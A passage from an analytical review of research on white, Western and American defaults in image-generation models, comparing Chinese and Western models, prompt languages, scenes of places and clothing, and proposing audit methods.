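OpenAI has released two successors to GPT Image 1.5 since Balestri's test. It published a safety report for each: *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) in September. Both describe tests of whether users could obtain forbidden pictures, such as sexual or extremist ones. Neither includes a test of the race, sex or skin tone of the people the models draw by default.

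Researchers outside the company have examined some of the newer models, though mostly with more detailed prompts than Balestri's. Dai and colleagues rated how closely pictures for neutral descriptions matched a known stereotype, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 scored 3.49, the highest of four models, compared with 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16, but it returned no picture for 21% of the requests, mostly ones involving race, religion or jobs. The scenes were selected for their stereotypes and cover much more than race, so the scores don't show how often the models draw white people. But they also don't suggest that stereotyped defaults disappeared with the newest models.

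Alvero and colleagues came closer to having the data for a direct answer. They gave all 27 of their generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, some prompts that named no race or nationality. But they analysed how attractive the faces were, not the mix of races these prompts produced. They have published their scripts for generating the pictures, so another team could rerun these prompts and count how often each race appears.

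Ordinary users may get different results than an auditor using the same model, since a chat product may revise the prompt differently from the programming interfaces that Balestri used. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Images 2.0, in its thinking mode, can search the web and reason about "a basic prompt" before it produces the final picture.

The number of people in the picture also affects who appears. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) compared pictures of a single software engineer with pictures of a software team, using GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4, and found that the teams were more varied. Most types of team prompt produced mainly groups with several skin tones, and GPT Image 2's team pictures showed no significant bias toward men.

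One possible reason is that a picture of one person can't show variety. If a model draws the most typical face each time, a modest majority of white people in what it has learned could become a near-total majority across 1,600 separate portraits. A team picture can show several kinds of people at once, and companies' photographs of their teams often do. So a model that draws a white person almost every time for "a person" might draw a mixed group for "ten people".

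## Comparing models built in China and the West, and prompts in different languages

When an American model prompted in English defaults to white people, there could be several causes. The developers may have built their own culture into the model. The English word "person" may be associated with pictures of white people. Or the web may contain a lot of pictures of white people, regardless of who collects them or what language the captions are in.

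Comparing Chinese and Western models, and prompts in different languages, helps to narrow down where the defaults come from. If they come from the makers' own culture, Chinese models should draw mostly Chinese faces. If they come from English wording, the same request in another language should produce different people. Both tests are most informative when the prediction fails. A Chinese model that draws white people would be evidence against the first explanation, but one that draws Chinese people might do so because of its staff, its captions or a decision to please local customers. A model may also respond differently to Finnish because Finnish captions accompany different pictures, or because it barely understands Finnish.

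### Eight models and one plain prompt

In the first comparison, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men*, Mengting Wei and colleagues tested four Western and four Chinese models, all released between 2023 and 2025 and free to download. They collected 1,000 faces from each model for the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" and 1,000 more for each of six versions that added an emotion, such as "a sad person". Of the 56,000 faces, only the 8,000 from the plain prompt show the default.

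They labelled the faces with a classifier trained on FairFace, the photograph collection that Wolfe and Caliskan used to test CLIP. The classifier sorted the faces into white, Black, Asian (East and Southeast Asian) and "others" (Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern).

The classifier chose the right one of the four groups for 90% of 739 photographs of real people. Wei and colleagues also prompted the eight models for people of stated races, and the classifier's label matched the request for 88% of 40,000 faces. DeepFace, the program Balestri used to get the figure of 96% white, matched the request for 80% of the same faces. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the generators, since a model doesn't always draw the person requested.

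The classifier almost never confused Asian faces with white ones. Even when the prompts included emotions, it labelled no more than 2% of the Asian faces white. It was worse at telling white faces from "others", and in those same tests it missed 20% to 30% of the faces the models had drawn as white. The 19 volunteers in a small study had similar difficulty. They recognised at least 89% of the white, Black and Asian faces but often mixed up the Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern ones. The classifier's labels are good enough for comparing Chinese and Western models, because that comparison depends mainly on telling Asian faces from white ones.

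The reference distribution was the world's population. No agency publishes worldwide statistics on race, so the researchers built their own from United Nations population figures. They counted people in Europe as white, in sub-Saharan Africa as Black, in East and Southeast Asia as Asian, and in India, Latin America and most other places as "others". For the United States and Canada, they used census data. By this count, about 11% of people are white. That is probably a little low, because an Argentine of Italian descent counts among the "others", although the classifier might well label a picture of him white.

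### Measuring the distance from the world's population

To express how far a model's output is from the reference distribution, the researchers used total variation distance (TVD). If P(i) is the share of a model's pictures in category i and Q(i) is that category's share of the world's population, then

TVD = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

The result is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they have no category in common. It equals the share of pictures that would have to move to another category to make them match. For example, 3.0% of the people drawn by the Western model Proteus were women, compared with 49.7% of the world's population, so its TVD for sex is

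½ (|0.030 − 0.497| + |0.970 − 0.503|) = 0.467

About 47 of every 100 pictures would have to show a woman instead of a man. These are the results for all eight models with the plain prompt:

| Model | Built in | Women | Black faces | TVD for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | West | 36.0% | 8.8% | 0.24 |
| Proteus | West | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | West | 17.2% | 13.9% | 0.23 |
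| SANA | West | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.72 |
| Hunyuan | China | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0.64 |
| Qwen-Image | China | 12.7% | 20.1% | 0.23 |
| Kolors | China | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0.74 |
| Wan2.1 | China | 47.2% | 20.0% | 0.39 |

Proteus, SANA and Kolors generated more than 80% white faces, while Hunyuan generated about 90% Asian faces. Total variation distance (TVD) doesn't show this difference, because it measures how far a model's output is from the reference but not in which direction.

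No group's share of a model's pictures can differ from its share of the world's population by more than the TVD. White people are about 11% of the world's population, so among the other models, the white share must have been well under half for FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, and no more than about half for Wan2.1. This is consistent with the overall figure for all eight models, in which white faces made up 49% of the pictures. If three models were above 80%, the other five averaged 30% at most.

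An overwhelming white default therefore appeared in three of the eight models, two Western and one Chinese. Wei and colleagues are right that most of the models overrepresent white people, but only relative to the world population. Relative to the American population, which is about 60% white, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 probably show too few white people. The baseline matters just as much for Hunyuan, whose faces are far from representative of the world but close to the population of China, which is about 91% Han Chinese.

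### Whether Chinese and Western models converge

The researchers conclude that Western and Chinese models "converge on similar biases". Their main evidence compares the average racial mix of the four Western models with that of the four Chinese ones. Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the two averages differed by only 0.02. Models from the same region differed from each other far more, by 0.31 on average among the Western models and 0.46 among the Chinese ones.

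Averages can match even when the models behind them are very different. The Western models Proteus and SANA drew 3% and 95% women. Their average is 49%, almost exactly the share of women in the world, although Proteus has a TVD of 0.47 for sex and SANA one of 0.45. The Chinese models Kolors and Wan2.1 drew 46% and 47% women, so their average is 47%. The two averages are close, but each of the Western models differs from each of the Chinese ones by more than 40 percentage points.

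A fairer test would compare every Western model with every Chinese one and check whether these pairs differ more than pairs from the same region. Wei and colleagues report only the same-region pairs, but the table has enough data to make the cross-region comparison for sex. The share of women differs by an average of 37 percentage points between a Western and a Chinese model, 49 between two Western models and 35 between two Chinese ones. So knowing where a model was built helps very little in predicting whether it will draw men or women. This doesn't show convergence, which would require the models to resemble one another.

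The same calculation for race needs each model's exact share of every racial group, but the paper gives this only for Black faces. The researchers have published their data, so someone else could do it. The available details show that one model, Hunyuan, has a large effect on the Chinese models' average. Young Asian women were the most common type of person across the four Chinese models, at 23% of the pictures, compared with 7% across the Western models. Given Hunyuan's shares of Asian, female and young faces, it must account for at least 17 of those 23 percentage points.

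A second test in the paper has a similar weakness. It compares the two groups' average TVDs, which for race are both 0.50, but models can be equally far from the world's population and still have different defaults. SANA is far from it because it draws white people, and Hunyuan because it draws Asian people. The test could also miss a real difference because, with only four models in each group, it would find a difference statistically significant only if the two groups' TVDs didn't overlap at all.

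The emotion prompts are better evidence that the models have something in common. Across all eight models, the white share rose from 49% to 81% when the prompt asked for a disgusted person and to 82% for a fearful person, but fell to 43% for a happy person. Prompts for negative emotions also produced more men and more middle-aged people, and the shifts generally went in the same direction in both regional groups. Similar training images are a more likely explanation than developers in Beijing and California independently making the same odd choice, but nobody outside the companies has examined the Chinese models' training data closely enough to confirm it.

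Kolors is the clearest counterexample to the idea that models reflect their makers' own population. More than 80% of the faces it draws are white, although its developer, Kuaishou, is Chinese. Hunyuan, another Chinese model, does have a Chinese default. Four models are too few to say which pattern is more typical.

### The same Chinese models prompted in Chinese

Wei and colleagues translated the plain prompt into Chinese and ran it on all four Chinese models, including Kolors, with the other settings unchanged. White people were still overrepresented, so the English wording of the original prompt can't be the whole reason Kolors draws white people.

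It is less clear whether prompting in Chinese changed the racial mix of the people pictured. The researchers write in the main text that Chinese prompts raised the share of white faces in Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1, but in the supplement they write that Chinese prompts slightly raised the share of Asian faces in the same three models. Both statements can be true only if the shares of Black people and "others" fell enough to offset both increases. That is possible, but the researchers don't mention it or give the exact percentages. Until someone recounts the pictures, the safest reading is that Hunyuan was already close to the racial makeup of China's population and Chinese prompts did not bring the other two models close to it.

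Kolors drew 46% women for the English prompt but 0.3% for the Chinese one, although the Chinese wording doesn't specify sex. The other three models had no similar gap. The researchers suggest that gender-neutral words for people in Chinese captions may mostly accompany pictures of men, or that the developers balanced the sexes only for English prompts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In English, Kolors was one of the two models out of eight with the most even balance of men and women, so testing it only in English would have missed the imbalance.

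### More languages, and mostly evidence about sex

A much larger experiment confirms that the language of a prompt can change the people in a picture, although it too examined sex and not race. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) gave five multilingual models 3,630 prompts in nine languages. The prompts named 150 occupations and 20 traits, such as "an ambitious person". They generated 100 portraits for each prompt with each model, more than 1.8 million in total, and used FairFace to label each person as male or female.

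For each prompt, the study measured how far the results were from an even split between men and women, then averaged these distances. (With only two categories, this distance is the same as the TVD from a 50:50 reference.) All five models were far from an even split, but how far varied by language. MultiFusion, for example, was much more skewed in Spanish than in French.

Grammatical gender can affect the images, but it didn't explain the overall pattern. German, Spanish, French, Italian and Arabic normally use the masculine form of a job title when the person's sex is unknown. In one example, the English word "lawyer" produced a woman and the German masculine "Jurist" produced a man. But the models were also skewed in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender.

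Friedrich and colleagues then replaced job titles with descriptions of the work, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". This reduced the skew on average but didn't remove it, and the models more often failed to produce a recognisable face. The models were able to draw women in jobs such as firefighting, and did so almost every time when the prompt used an explicitly feminine job title.

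In the same experiment, models looked less biased in languages they had not been trained on, because they could hardly interpret the prompts and returned almost random pictures. In some cases the researchers had to generate thousands of pictures to get 100 with a face. A balanced result in an unfamiliar language may therefore mean only that the model did not follow the prompt.

The paper's only evidence on race is a set of sample pictures of accountants, made with prompts in five European languages. Most of the accountants look like white men. This suggests that switching from English to Italian doesn't remove a white default, but the researchers didn't count faces by race, and the samples don't cover any non-European languages.

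### When the language of the prompt overrides its meaning

In *SoS* (short for "Surface-over-Semantics"), Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt can override the culture it names. They wrote prompts in 14 languages asking for people from 171 cultures, then checked whether the pictures followed the culture or the language. For example, a model asked in Finnish for "a German person" might return a picture of someone who looks Finnish.

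Their score compares each picture with two averages. One is the average embedding of all pictures of the named culture, whatever the language, and the other is the average embedding of all pictures from prompts in that language, whatever the culture. The score is the picture's similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second:

SoS = cos(culture average, picture) − cos(language average, picture)

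A negative score means that a picture resembles pictures from prompts in the same language more than pictures of the same culture. Six of the seven models had negative scores on average. The exception was AltDiffusion, which was trained on nine languages, but its pictures still tended to follow the prompt's language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not among the nine. The prompt's language seems to outweigh culture mainly when a model handles that language poorly.

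The averages were all between about −0.05 and 0.05, so the score alone doesn't show how different the pictures look. Holtermann and colleagues therefore had another AI model describe the pictures and looked for words that were unusually common in the descriptions for each language. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and one version of Stable Diffusion included trees in more than 68% of its pictures for Finnish prompts. Amharic prompts produced dry, sandy landscapes. More than 16% of AltDiffusion's pictures for Hindi prompts included saris, whatever nationality the prompt named.

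Urman and colleagues found similar clichés about Finland in rewritten prompts. Holtermann and colleagues gave open models the prompts directly, so this kind of cliché can appear without rewriting.

Some of the changes were unrelated to culture. The model Kandinsky 3 often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes for prompts in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and several other languages. A negative score can therefore reflect similar-looking images from misunderstood prompts as well as a cultural stereotype.

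The study doesn't show who these models draw by default, because every prompt named a culture. But if a prompt's language can override the culture a user asks for, it could plausibly have at least as much influence when the user names none. The evidence is clearest for surroundings and clothing, and the researchers did not count how often people's apparent race changed.

### Values in newer systems

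The language of the prompt affects the newest systems much less, at least in the values their pictures express. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these systems, including Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 2 and HiDream-O1, which is from a Chinese company. Its 960 prompts describe social situations that people could handle in different ways, such as a family setting house rules. A picture might show the father announcing the rules or the children helping to write them.

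The values come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, which include power distance (how far people accept unequal authority) and individualism. Three AI models looked for evidence of each value in a picture, and three checked the evidence and voted. If A is the number of pictures that support only one side of a dimension and B the number that support only the other, the score is

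S = (A − B) / (A + B + pictures that support both)

Scores run from −1 to 1, and pictures that support neither side don't count. For power distance, all six systems scored between −0.60 and −0.79, so they strongly favoured scenes where people treat one another as equals. They also favoured enjoyment over restraint. The paper also describes the systems as individualist, but that result is much weaker, with scores from −0.02 to 0.34.

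Lyu and colleagues changed language and country one at a time, whereas Urman and colleagues changed them together in their WORLDVIEW benchmark. Switching from English to Chinese without naming a country typically moved a score by about 0.07, and none of the 36 scores changed sign. Hindi and Thai, tested on three commercial systems, had equally small effects. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States had a larger effect. With English prompts, it raised power distance by 0.31 on average and lowered individualism by 0.22. In one case, Nano Banana 2 drew a guest bowing slightly and offering something with both hands to an older host.

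Prompts that named no country generally produced values closer to those for the United States than to those for China. Adding "the United States" to an English prompt changed the average score on any dimension by no more than 0.06. These results are consistent with either an American default or a broader Western one, because the only other countries in the experiment were China, India and Thailand. Scenes set in Sweden or Australia might have matched the plain prompts just as well.

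The measurements also depend heavily on AI judges. Five people from the researchers' laboratory checked 20 pictures, none of them from GPT Image 2, and agreed with the preferred automatic method on about 80% of the labels. An AI judge that associates China with hierarchy might label a small bow as deference when a Chinese viewer would see ordinary politeness. That could inflate the effect of naming China, but it would not easily explain why changing only the language had so little effect.

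### What would explain these results

The results for language seem to conflict. Finnish prompts filled older models' pictures with snow, while Chinese prompts hardly affected newer models' pictures. This is most likely because newer systems understand more languages. Some may also translate every prompt into English first, as Friedrich and colleagues warn about commercial systems. The image model would then receive a Hindi prompt in English, so similar results in the two languages would not show what it has learned from Hindi captions.

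Neither the developer's country nor the language of the prompt fully explains the white default. Kolors, built by a Chinese company, draws mostly white people even when prompted in Chinese. The default may come from pictures that the models' training data share, or each developer may create it separately through its choice of training data and later tuning. The large differences between models from the same region suggest that developers' choices have some effect, while the models' similar responses to words such as "disgusted" suggest that shared pictures do too.

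The biggest gap in the research is how the prompt's language affects the race of the people shown by the products most people use. Wei and colleagues counted faces by race in two languages, but only for downloadable models. Lyu and colleagues tested commercial systems in four languages but measured values rather than race. An audit would fill much of this gap if it ran the prompt "a person" in a dozen languages on the main commercial systems and labelled the faces by race. The auditor would also need to know whether each system had translated the prompt before generating the image.

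## Places, ceremonies and clothing, with and without a country named

A picture can show a model's cultural default even if it contains no people. A prompt for "a house" doesn't specify a country, just as "a person" doesn't specify a race. Some researchers have used prompts with no country named and checked which countries the pictures resemble. Others have named a country to see how the pictures change.

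### Scenes with no country named

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked people whether generated pictures looked like the places where they lived. They chose ten common nouns: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. They made pictures of each with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, half from prompts such as "high definition image of a house" and half from prompts such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". In all, 540 people in 27 countries rated 80 pictures each, from 1 (not at all like their surroundings) to 5 (very much like them). These are the average ratings for ten of the countries:

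| Country | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 | 0.87 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 | 1.59 |
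| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| All 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

When the prompt named no country, only people in the United States and India gave average scores above 3. "Western" is a poor description of this default, since scores from Greece and Finland were as low as Japan's, and South Africa's were higher than the United Kingdom's. "English-speaking" isn't much better, because Australia and New Zealand were both below average. For houses, the default looked North American, since people in the United States and Canada gave DALL·E 2's houses an average of 3.95, compared with 2.09 from everyone else.

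The differences in the last column are more informative than the ratings themselves, because raters in one country may be more generous than raters in another, and comparing a country's two scores largely cancels this out. Naming the United States hardly changed the ratings, while naming Finland or Japan raised them by about 1.6 points. Urman and colleagues found the same contrast between the United States and Finland when they compared rewritten prompts.

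Only part of the increase comes from the country's name. The longer prompts also contained the word "typical", and participants generally found the resulting pictures more realistic and said this influenced their ratings. Flags exaggerate the effect too, because a picture of one flag can match only one country. If naming the country raised the rating for flags from 1 to 5, this alone would add 0.4 to the average over ten nouns. That could account for most of India's increase, but only a quarter of Japan's.

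India's high score is surprising if the default is American. Basu and colleagues found that scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but had almost no correlation with its income per person (−0.03). They suggest the training data may contain many pictures from populous countries. But India has so many more people than any of the other 26 countries that it alone could account for much of the correlation with population.

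The result for income is weak evidence about poor countries, because hardly any are in the sample. Basu and colleagues sought participants in 88 countries but got only three responses from Kenya, two from Nigeria and none from Egypt or Ethiopia. For prompts that didn't name a country, each participant saw only four pictures per noun, two from each model, which is very few for identifying a default.

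### Beautiful towns and ordinary weddings

In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 prompts on 160 topics, entered the same prompts into Google Image Search, and had several people label the results. For flattering descriptions of places, such as "a beautiful town", 99% of the pictures from both models looked Western, compared with about 62% of the search results. Another 30% of the search results looked Asian and 8% looked Middle Eastern.

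The search results show roughly which pictures the web offers for the same words. If the models had only reproduced the web's mix, about a third of their beautiful towns would have looked non-Western. Almost none did, so the models seem to have exaggerated an existing imbalance. This counts against Offert and Phan's view that image models learn Western visual culture "accurately". As with single portraits, a model may be drawing roughly the most typical example every time.

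However, search results are not a random sample of the training data. Google ranks pictures and may deliberately show a varied mix, while the makers of a training set filter it in other ways. A stricter comparison would use the training pictures whose captions contain "beautiful town". The search results also included no African towns, since the shares reported for other places account for all the pictures.

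"Beautiful" also makes the prompt less neutral. With unflattering descriptions such as "slum" or "underdeveloped area", only 33% of Stable Diffusion's pictures looked Western and 37% looked African. (The Middle Eastern share is 21% in the paper's text and 27% in its table, but the table's figures total 105%, so 21% is more likely.) The contrast shows that the model associates prosperity with the West, a stereotype about places. It doesn't show what the model would draw for "a town", for which Porikli and Porikli report no figure.

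Their prompts for ceremonies come closer to testing the default. Stable Diffusion's weddings all looked Western, as did 94% of its funerals and holidays, and the labellers couldn't place the rest. About 83% of the pictures for prompts about religion, such as "a place of worship", had Christian symbols or settings, although fewer than a third of the world's people are Christian. Porikli and Porikli give no search figures for ceremonies, so it is unclear whether the model exaggerated the web's imbalance here too.

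A study presented in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, found a contrary result. The researchers sorted 30 countries into ten cultural groups and generated pictures of food, buildings, festivals and other subjects with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They trained classifiers on pictures from prompts that named a country, then used them to guess the origin of 40,500 pictures from prompts that didn't. On average, two classifiers assigned 24% of DALL·E 2's pictures to the group containing the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, compared with 9% and 3% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion.

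The five European and English-speaking groups together accounted for 51% to 61%, depending on the model. That is far more than their share of the world's population, but they were half of the ten groups, so random guessing would have given 50%. The clearer result is that Africa and South-East Asia appeared much less often than expected from their populations.

The wording of the prompts probably explains why Stable Diffusion showed no American default. They asked for things like "a special food from a country", which favors images with a strong national character. The model might produce an ordinary American kitchen for "a kitchen" but not for a prompt that asks for something special from a country.

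### An American and modern default

*Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Ismaila and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a wider range of subjects. It covered five open models, including Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX, and 36 kinds of subject, such as houses, desserts and farmers. Each prompt named one of six countries (China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States) or none, and specified a traditional version, a modern version or neither.

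To compare countries, the researchers converted each picture into a CLIP embedding and grouped similar embeddings into clusters. They then calculated what share of each country's pictures fell into each cluster. Two countries are close if their pictures are spread over the same clusters in similar proportions. If *c* is the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares and *J* is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, the closeness score is

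*h* = 2*c*(1 − *J*) / (*c* + 1 − *J*)

The score is near 1 only if the lists are similar by both measures. The highest average across the models was 0.892, between prompts naming the United States and prompts naming no country. China and Korea scored 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria 0.864. So pictures with no country named were very similar to American ones, though not identical, and resembled them about as much as Chinese pictures resembled Korean ones.

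Seo and colleagues call this a default to the "Global North", but the United States was the only Western country they tested, so Canadian or German pictures might have matched just as well. India's pictures were also often close to the American ones and to those with no country named. Similarly, Indian participants gave high ratings in the study by Basu and colleagues, but that study also found CLIP unreliable for measuring whether a picture fits a country. When CLIP was used to pick the more representative of two pictures, its choices matched people's only 52.4% of the time.

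Seo and colleagues measured whether each picture was closer to a typical traditional or a typical modern picture of its category. In all five models, pictures leaned modern when the prompt named the United States or no country. For the other countries, the average usually showed little lean either way, and only Kenya leaned clearly traditional, in one model. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals tended to look traditional for most countries but often looked modern for the United States and for prompts with no country. Adding "in Kenya" to a prompt for a house can therefore make the house look older as well as Kenyan.

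### What people wear when the prompt names their country

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) tested whether naming a country changes what people wear in generated pictures. The prompts described five ordinary activities: a couple cooking at home, a group drinking coffee in a café, a group jogging, a group playing football in a park, and a person working on a laptop at home. For each of 206 nationalities, Alsudais made one picture of each activity with DALL·E 3 and another with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 2,060 in total. Alsudais left out South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because OpenAI's system wouldn't produce the pictures.

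Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the pictures. The share was highest for cooking (44.7%) and coffee (42.5%), and lowest for working on a laptop (12.1%). By region, it was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Without the 210 pictures for the 21 Middle Eastern and North African countries, the overall share was about 24%. The share for low-income countries was 53.3%. Some of the traditional clothing in DALL·E 3's pictures may come from rewritten prompts, which often add the word "traditional".

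These percentages are hard to judge without knowing what people in each country wear. Many men in Oman and many women in India wear traditional clothes on an ordinary day, so a share of 70% is not necessarily too high. A group picture also counted if only one person in it wore traditional clothes, and in the football pictures that person could be a spectator.

The sports pictures provide a better test because clothes can be judged by whether they suit the activity, whatever people in that country usually wear. A long robe, for example, is impractical for football. Of the 824 pictures of jogging and football, 131 (15.9%) showed someone taking part in impractical clothes, including business suits as well as traditional clothing. Newer models also have this problem. The share was 18.2% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 13.6% for the older DALL·E 3.

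With only one picture per combination, some results could be due to chance. To check this, Alsudais took a country whose football pictures had shown impractical traditional clothes and generated five more with each model. Nine of the ten new pictures showed such clothes too. This suggests that the result is repeatable where the problem has already appeared, but not that every country's single picture is typical.

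### Misunderstood objects, and flags for Canada

The CHI researchers also tested how well models draw specific cultural objects. They chose 752 objects from their 30 countries, such as a Chinese Tang suit, and collected 50 real photographs of each. They trained 47 people to compare generated pictures with the photographs and rate the similarity from 1 to 5. Between 44% and 57% of the objects, depending on the model, scored below 3.

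Some of the worst failures came from misunderstood words. The models drew an ordinary suit for a Tang suit, replacing Chinese clothing with its Western equivalent, which looks like a Western default. They also drew drops of water for *drop*, a Dutch sweet, but that error came from treating a Dutch word as English, and the culture they got wrong was Western. So a low score doesn't always mean that a model has ignored a non-Western culture.

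Another error occurred when prompts named a country but no specific object. The model added a national symbol to the subject, typically a flag pattern on clothes. This happened in about 22% of the pictures of clothing and 27% of those of performances. Canada was the worst affected country in both versions of Stable Diffusion, and the United States was the worst affected in DALL·E 2. In one set of 50 pictures of Canadian clothing, 47 had this error. So naming a country can produce crude symbols even when the country is rich and Western.

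But all three models also produced their most varied pictures for the United States. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains and falls when many are near-copies. A model can put too many flags in pictures of Americans and still show them in more kinds of clothes and buildings than Pakistanis or Iranians. The pattern resembles Dyer's point about the variety of white people, applied to countries.

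### When a model edits a picture

If a picture gets a culture wrong, a user can ask the model to correct it. Seo and colleagues tested this by telling five editing models, five times in a row, to change the image to represent a certain subject in a certain country. Seventeen people with close knowledge of the six countries then rated the results for their own country, with three raters per country except India, which had two.

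Automatic scores for how well the pictures matched the prompt rose by only 0.7% on average, but human ratings fell sharply in most cases. For four of the five models, human ratings of Nigerian pictures fell by more than 60% between the original and the fifth edit.

Seo and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of cultural accuracy. However, ratings for American pictures also fell by more than 60% with the same four models, while ratings for Kenyan pictures fell by less than half with every model. The rating also averaged scores for cultural accuracy and image quality, so a blurred or distorted picture would lose points even if every cultural detail were right. The experiment shows that repeated editing ruins pictures and that the usual automatic score doesn't detect the damage, but it doesn't show that editing does more harm to pictures of non-Western cultures.

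In another experiment, the same researchers asked two models to convert pictures into a national style, such as "the Nigerian style". Pictures converted to an American style stayed photographic, but those converted to other styles often became drawings or paintings. The models also relied on simple markers such as flags and colour schemes instead of changing clothes, buildings and signs. The word "style" may have led the models to produce paintings, but the American prompt included it too, so it can't fully explain the difference. The researchers give examples from this experiment but no counts.

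They also criticise the models for leaving people's skin and facial features unchanged when the target was an African or Asian country. This criticism is weaker, because the stated aim was to change the scene while preserving the person's identity. A Chinese woman in Lagos is still Chinese, so it isn't obvious that a "Nigerian style" requires changing her face.

### Captions for colonial photographs

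Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *‘We can see a savage’*, studied the opposite task, in which an AI system describes a picture in words. They used 100 photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions in Europe and the United States that put colonised people on display, mostly between the 1880s and the 1930s. They collected 3,839 captions for the photographs from the description function of the image generator Midjourney and read them for signs of colonial attitudes.

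Researchers counted five kinds of harm in the first 2,000 captions. The most common was cultural erasure (54.5%), such as mistaking one people for another or describing a forced exhibition as a celebration. Essentialism, which reduces people to a few supposedly typical traits, appeared in 41.6%. Captions also portrayed people as savage or exotic (28.4%), as childlike (26.8%), or as animals or things (11.1%). For a photograph of six people from the Congo, most of them in their twenties, captions described them as children and the person who had brought them to London as a teacher. One caption contrasted them with "regular humans" because of their skin colour, explicitly treating white people as the default.

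This is best read as a case study. Alenichev and colleagues chose photographs that are common online, and Midjourney's filters rejected another 34. They didn't collect captions for a comparison group, such as photographs of European villagers from the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the language is due to the people's race and how much to old photographs in general. Midjourney's description function is also meant to suggest prompts for similar pictures, which may encourage invented details, like the coconuts and palm trees in some captions.

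Alenichev and colleagues counted the word "traditional" in a caption as essentialism, but they counted calling people's clothes "shirts" as cultural erasure. A caption can be wrong to emphasise a cultural difference or wrong to overlook it, and it avoids both mistakes only by naming the garment correctly. An image generator has a similar problem when a user names a country, except that it has to show specific clothes.

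### Recognition or stereotype

Someone who asks for joggers from Morocco presumably wants a picture that looks Moroccan. A group in plain running clothes on a park path could be anywhere, and the user might reasonably complain that the picture left out half the prompt. On this view, traditional clothing is a quick way to make the country recognisable rather than a stereotype. The flags on Canadian clothing support this view, since they suggest that models add national symbols to pictures of rich Western countries too.

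Alsudais also had three AI systems score how well the pictures matched their prompts. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing. For jogging, GPT-4.1 mini gave them 77.8 out of 100, compared with 69.1 for the others. Alsudais then scored the same pictures against prompts that left out the country, such as "a group of people jogging". This time, GPT-4.1 mini and ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, gave slightly higher scores to pictures without traditional clothing, although CLIP did not. Those two systems apparently associate the clothing with the country rather than the activity. An image generator that had learned the same association would add a robe because the prompt includes "Morocco", even if the activity is jogging.

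But a need for recognition can't explain every case. The saris that Holtermann and colleagues found in pictures from Hindi prompts, for example, appeared even when the prompt named another nationality. In *The elephant in the room* (2024), by Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, Midjourney responded to the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" by drawing an elephant as the doctor. The elephant makes Africa recognisable, but a sign on the clinic wall would too. Recognition requires only one clear cue, which need not be the same in every picture or get in the way of what people are doing.

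An auditor could test the two explanations by generating a large batch of pictures of "people from Morocco jogging" and another batch whose prompt adds a street sign reading "Rabat". Let *a* be the share of joggers in traditional clothing in the first batch, *b* the share in the second, and *r* the share among real joggers in Rabat, estimated from photographs. If the model uses clothing only to make the country recognisable, *b* should fall to about *r*, because the street sign already identifies the country. If *b* stays close to *a* and well above *r*, the model is stereotyping, and *b* − *r* measures how much.

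An ordinary shopfront or bus would be a safer choice for the added sign than a famous landmark, which might bring in costumes because tourist photographs often show the two together. The auditor should also run the test for countries such as Denmark and the United States, to check whether the extra clothing disappears more easily there.

A simpler version would use existing pictures. A researcher could cover the clothes in Alsudais's football pictures and ask people from each country where the scene is set. If they could still tell from the street, trees or buildings in the background, the robes weren't needed to identify the country.

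## Where in the system the default comes from

A white or American default could come from the training pictures, their captions, how engineers filter the pictures, how strictly the model follows a prompt, or revisions to the prompt. Correcting one of these may not correct the others.

### Who is in the training pictures

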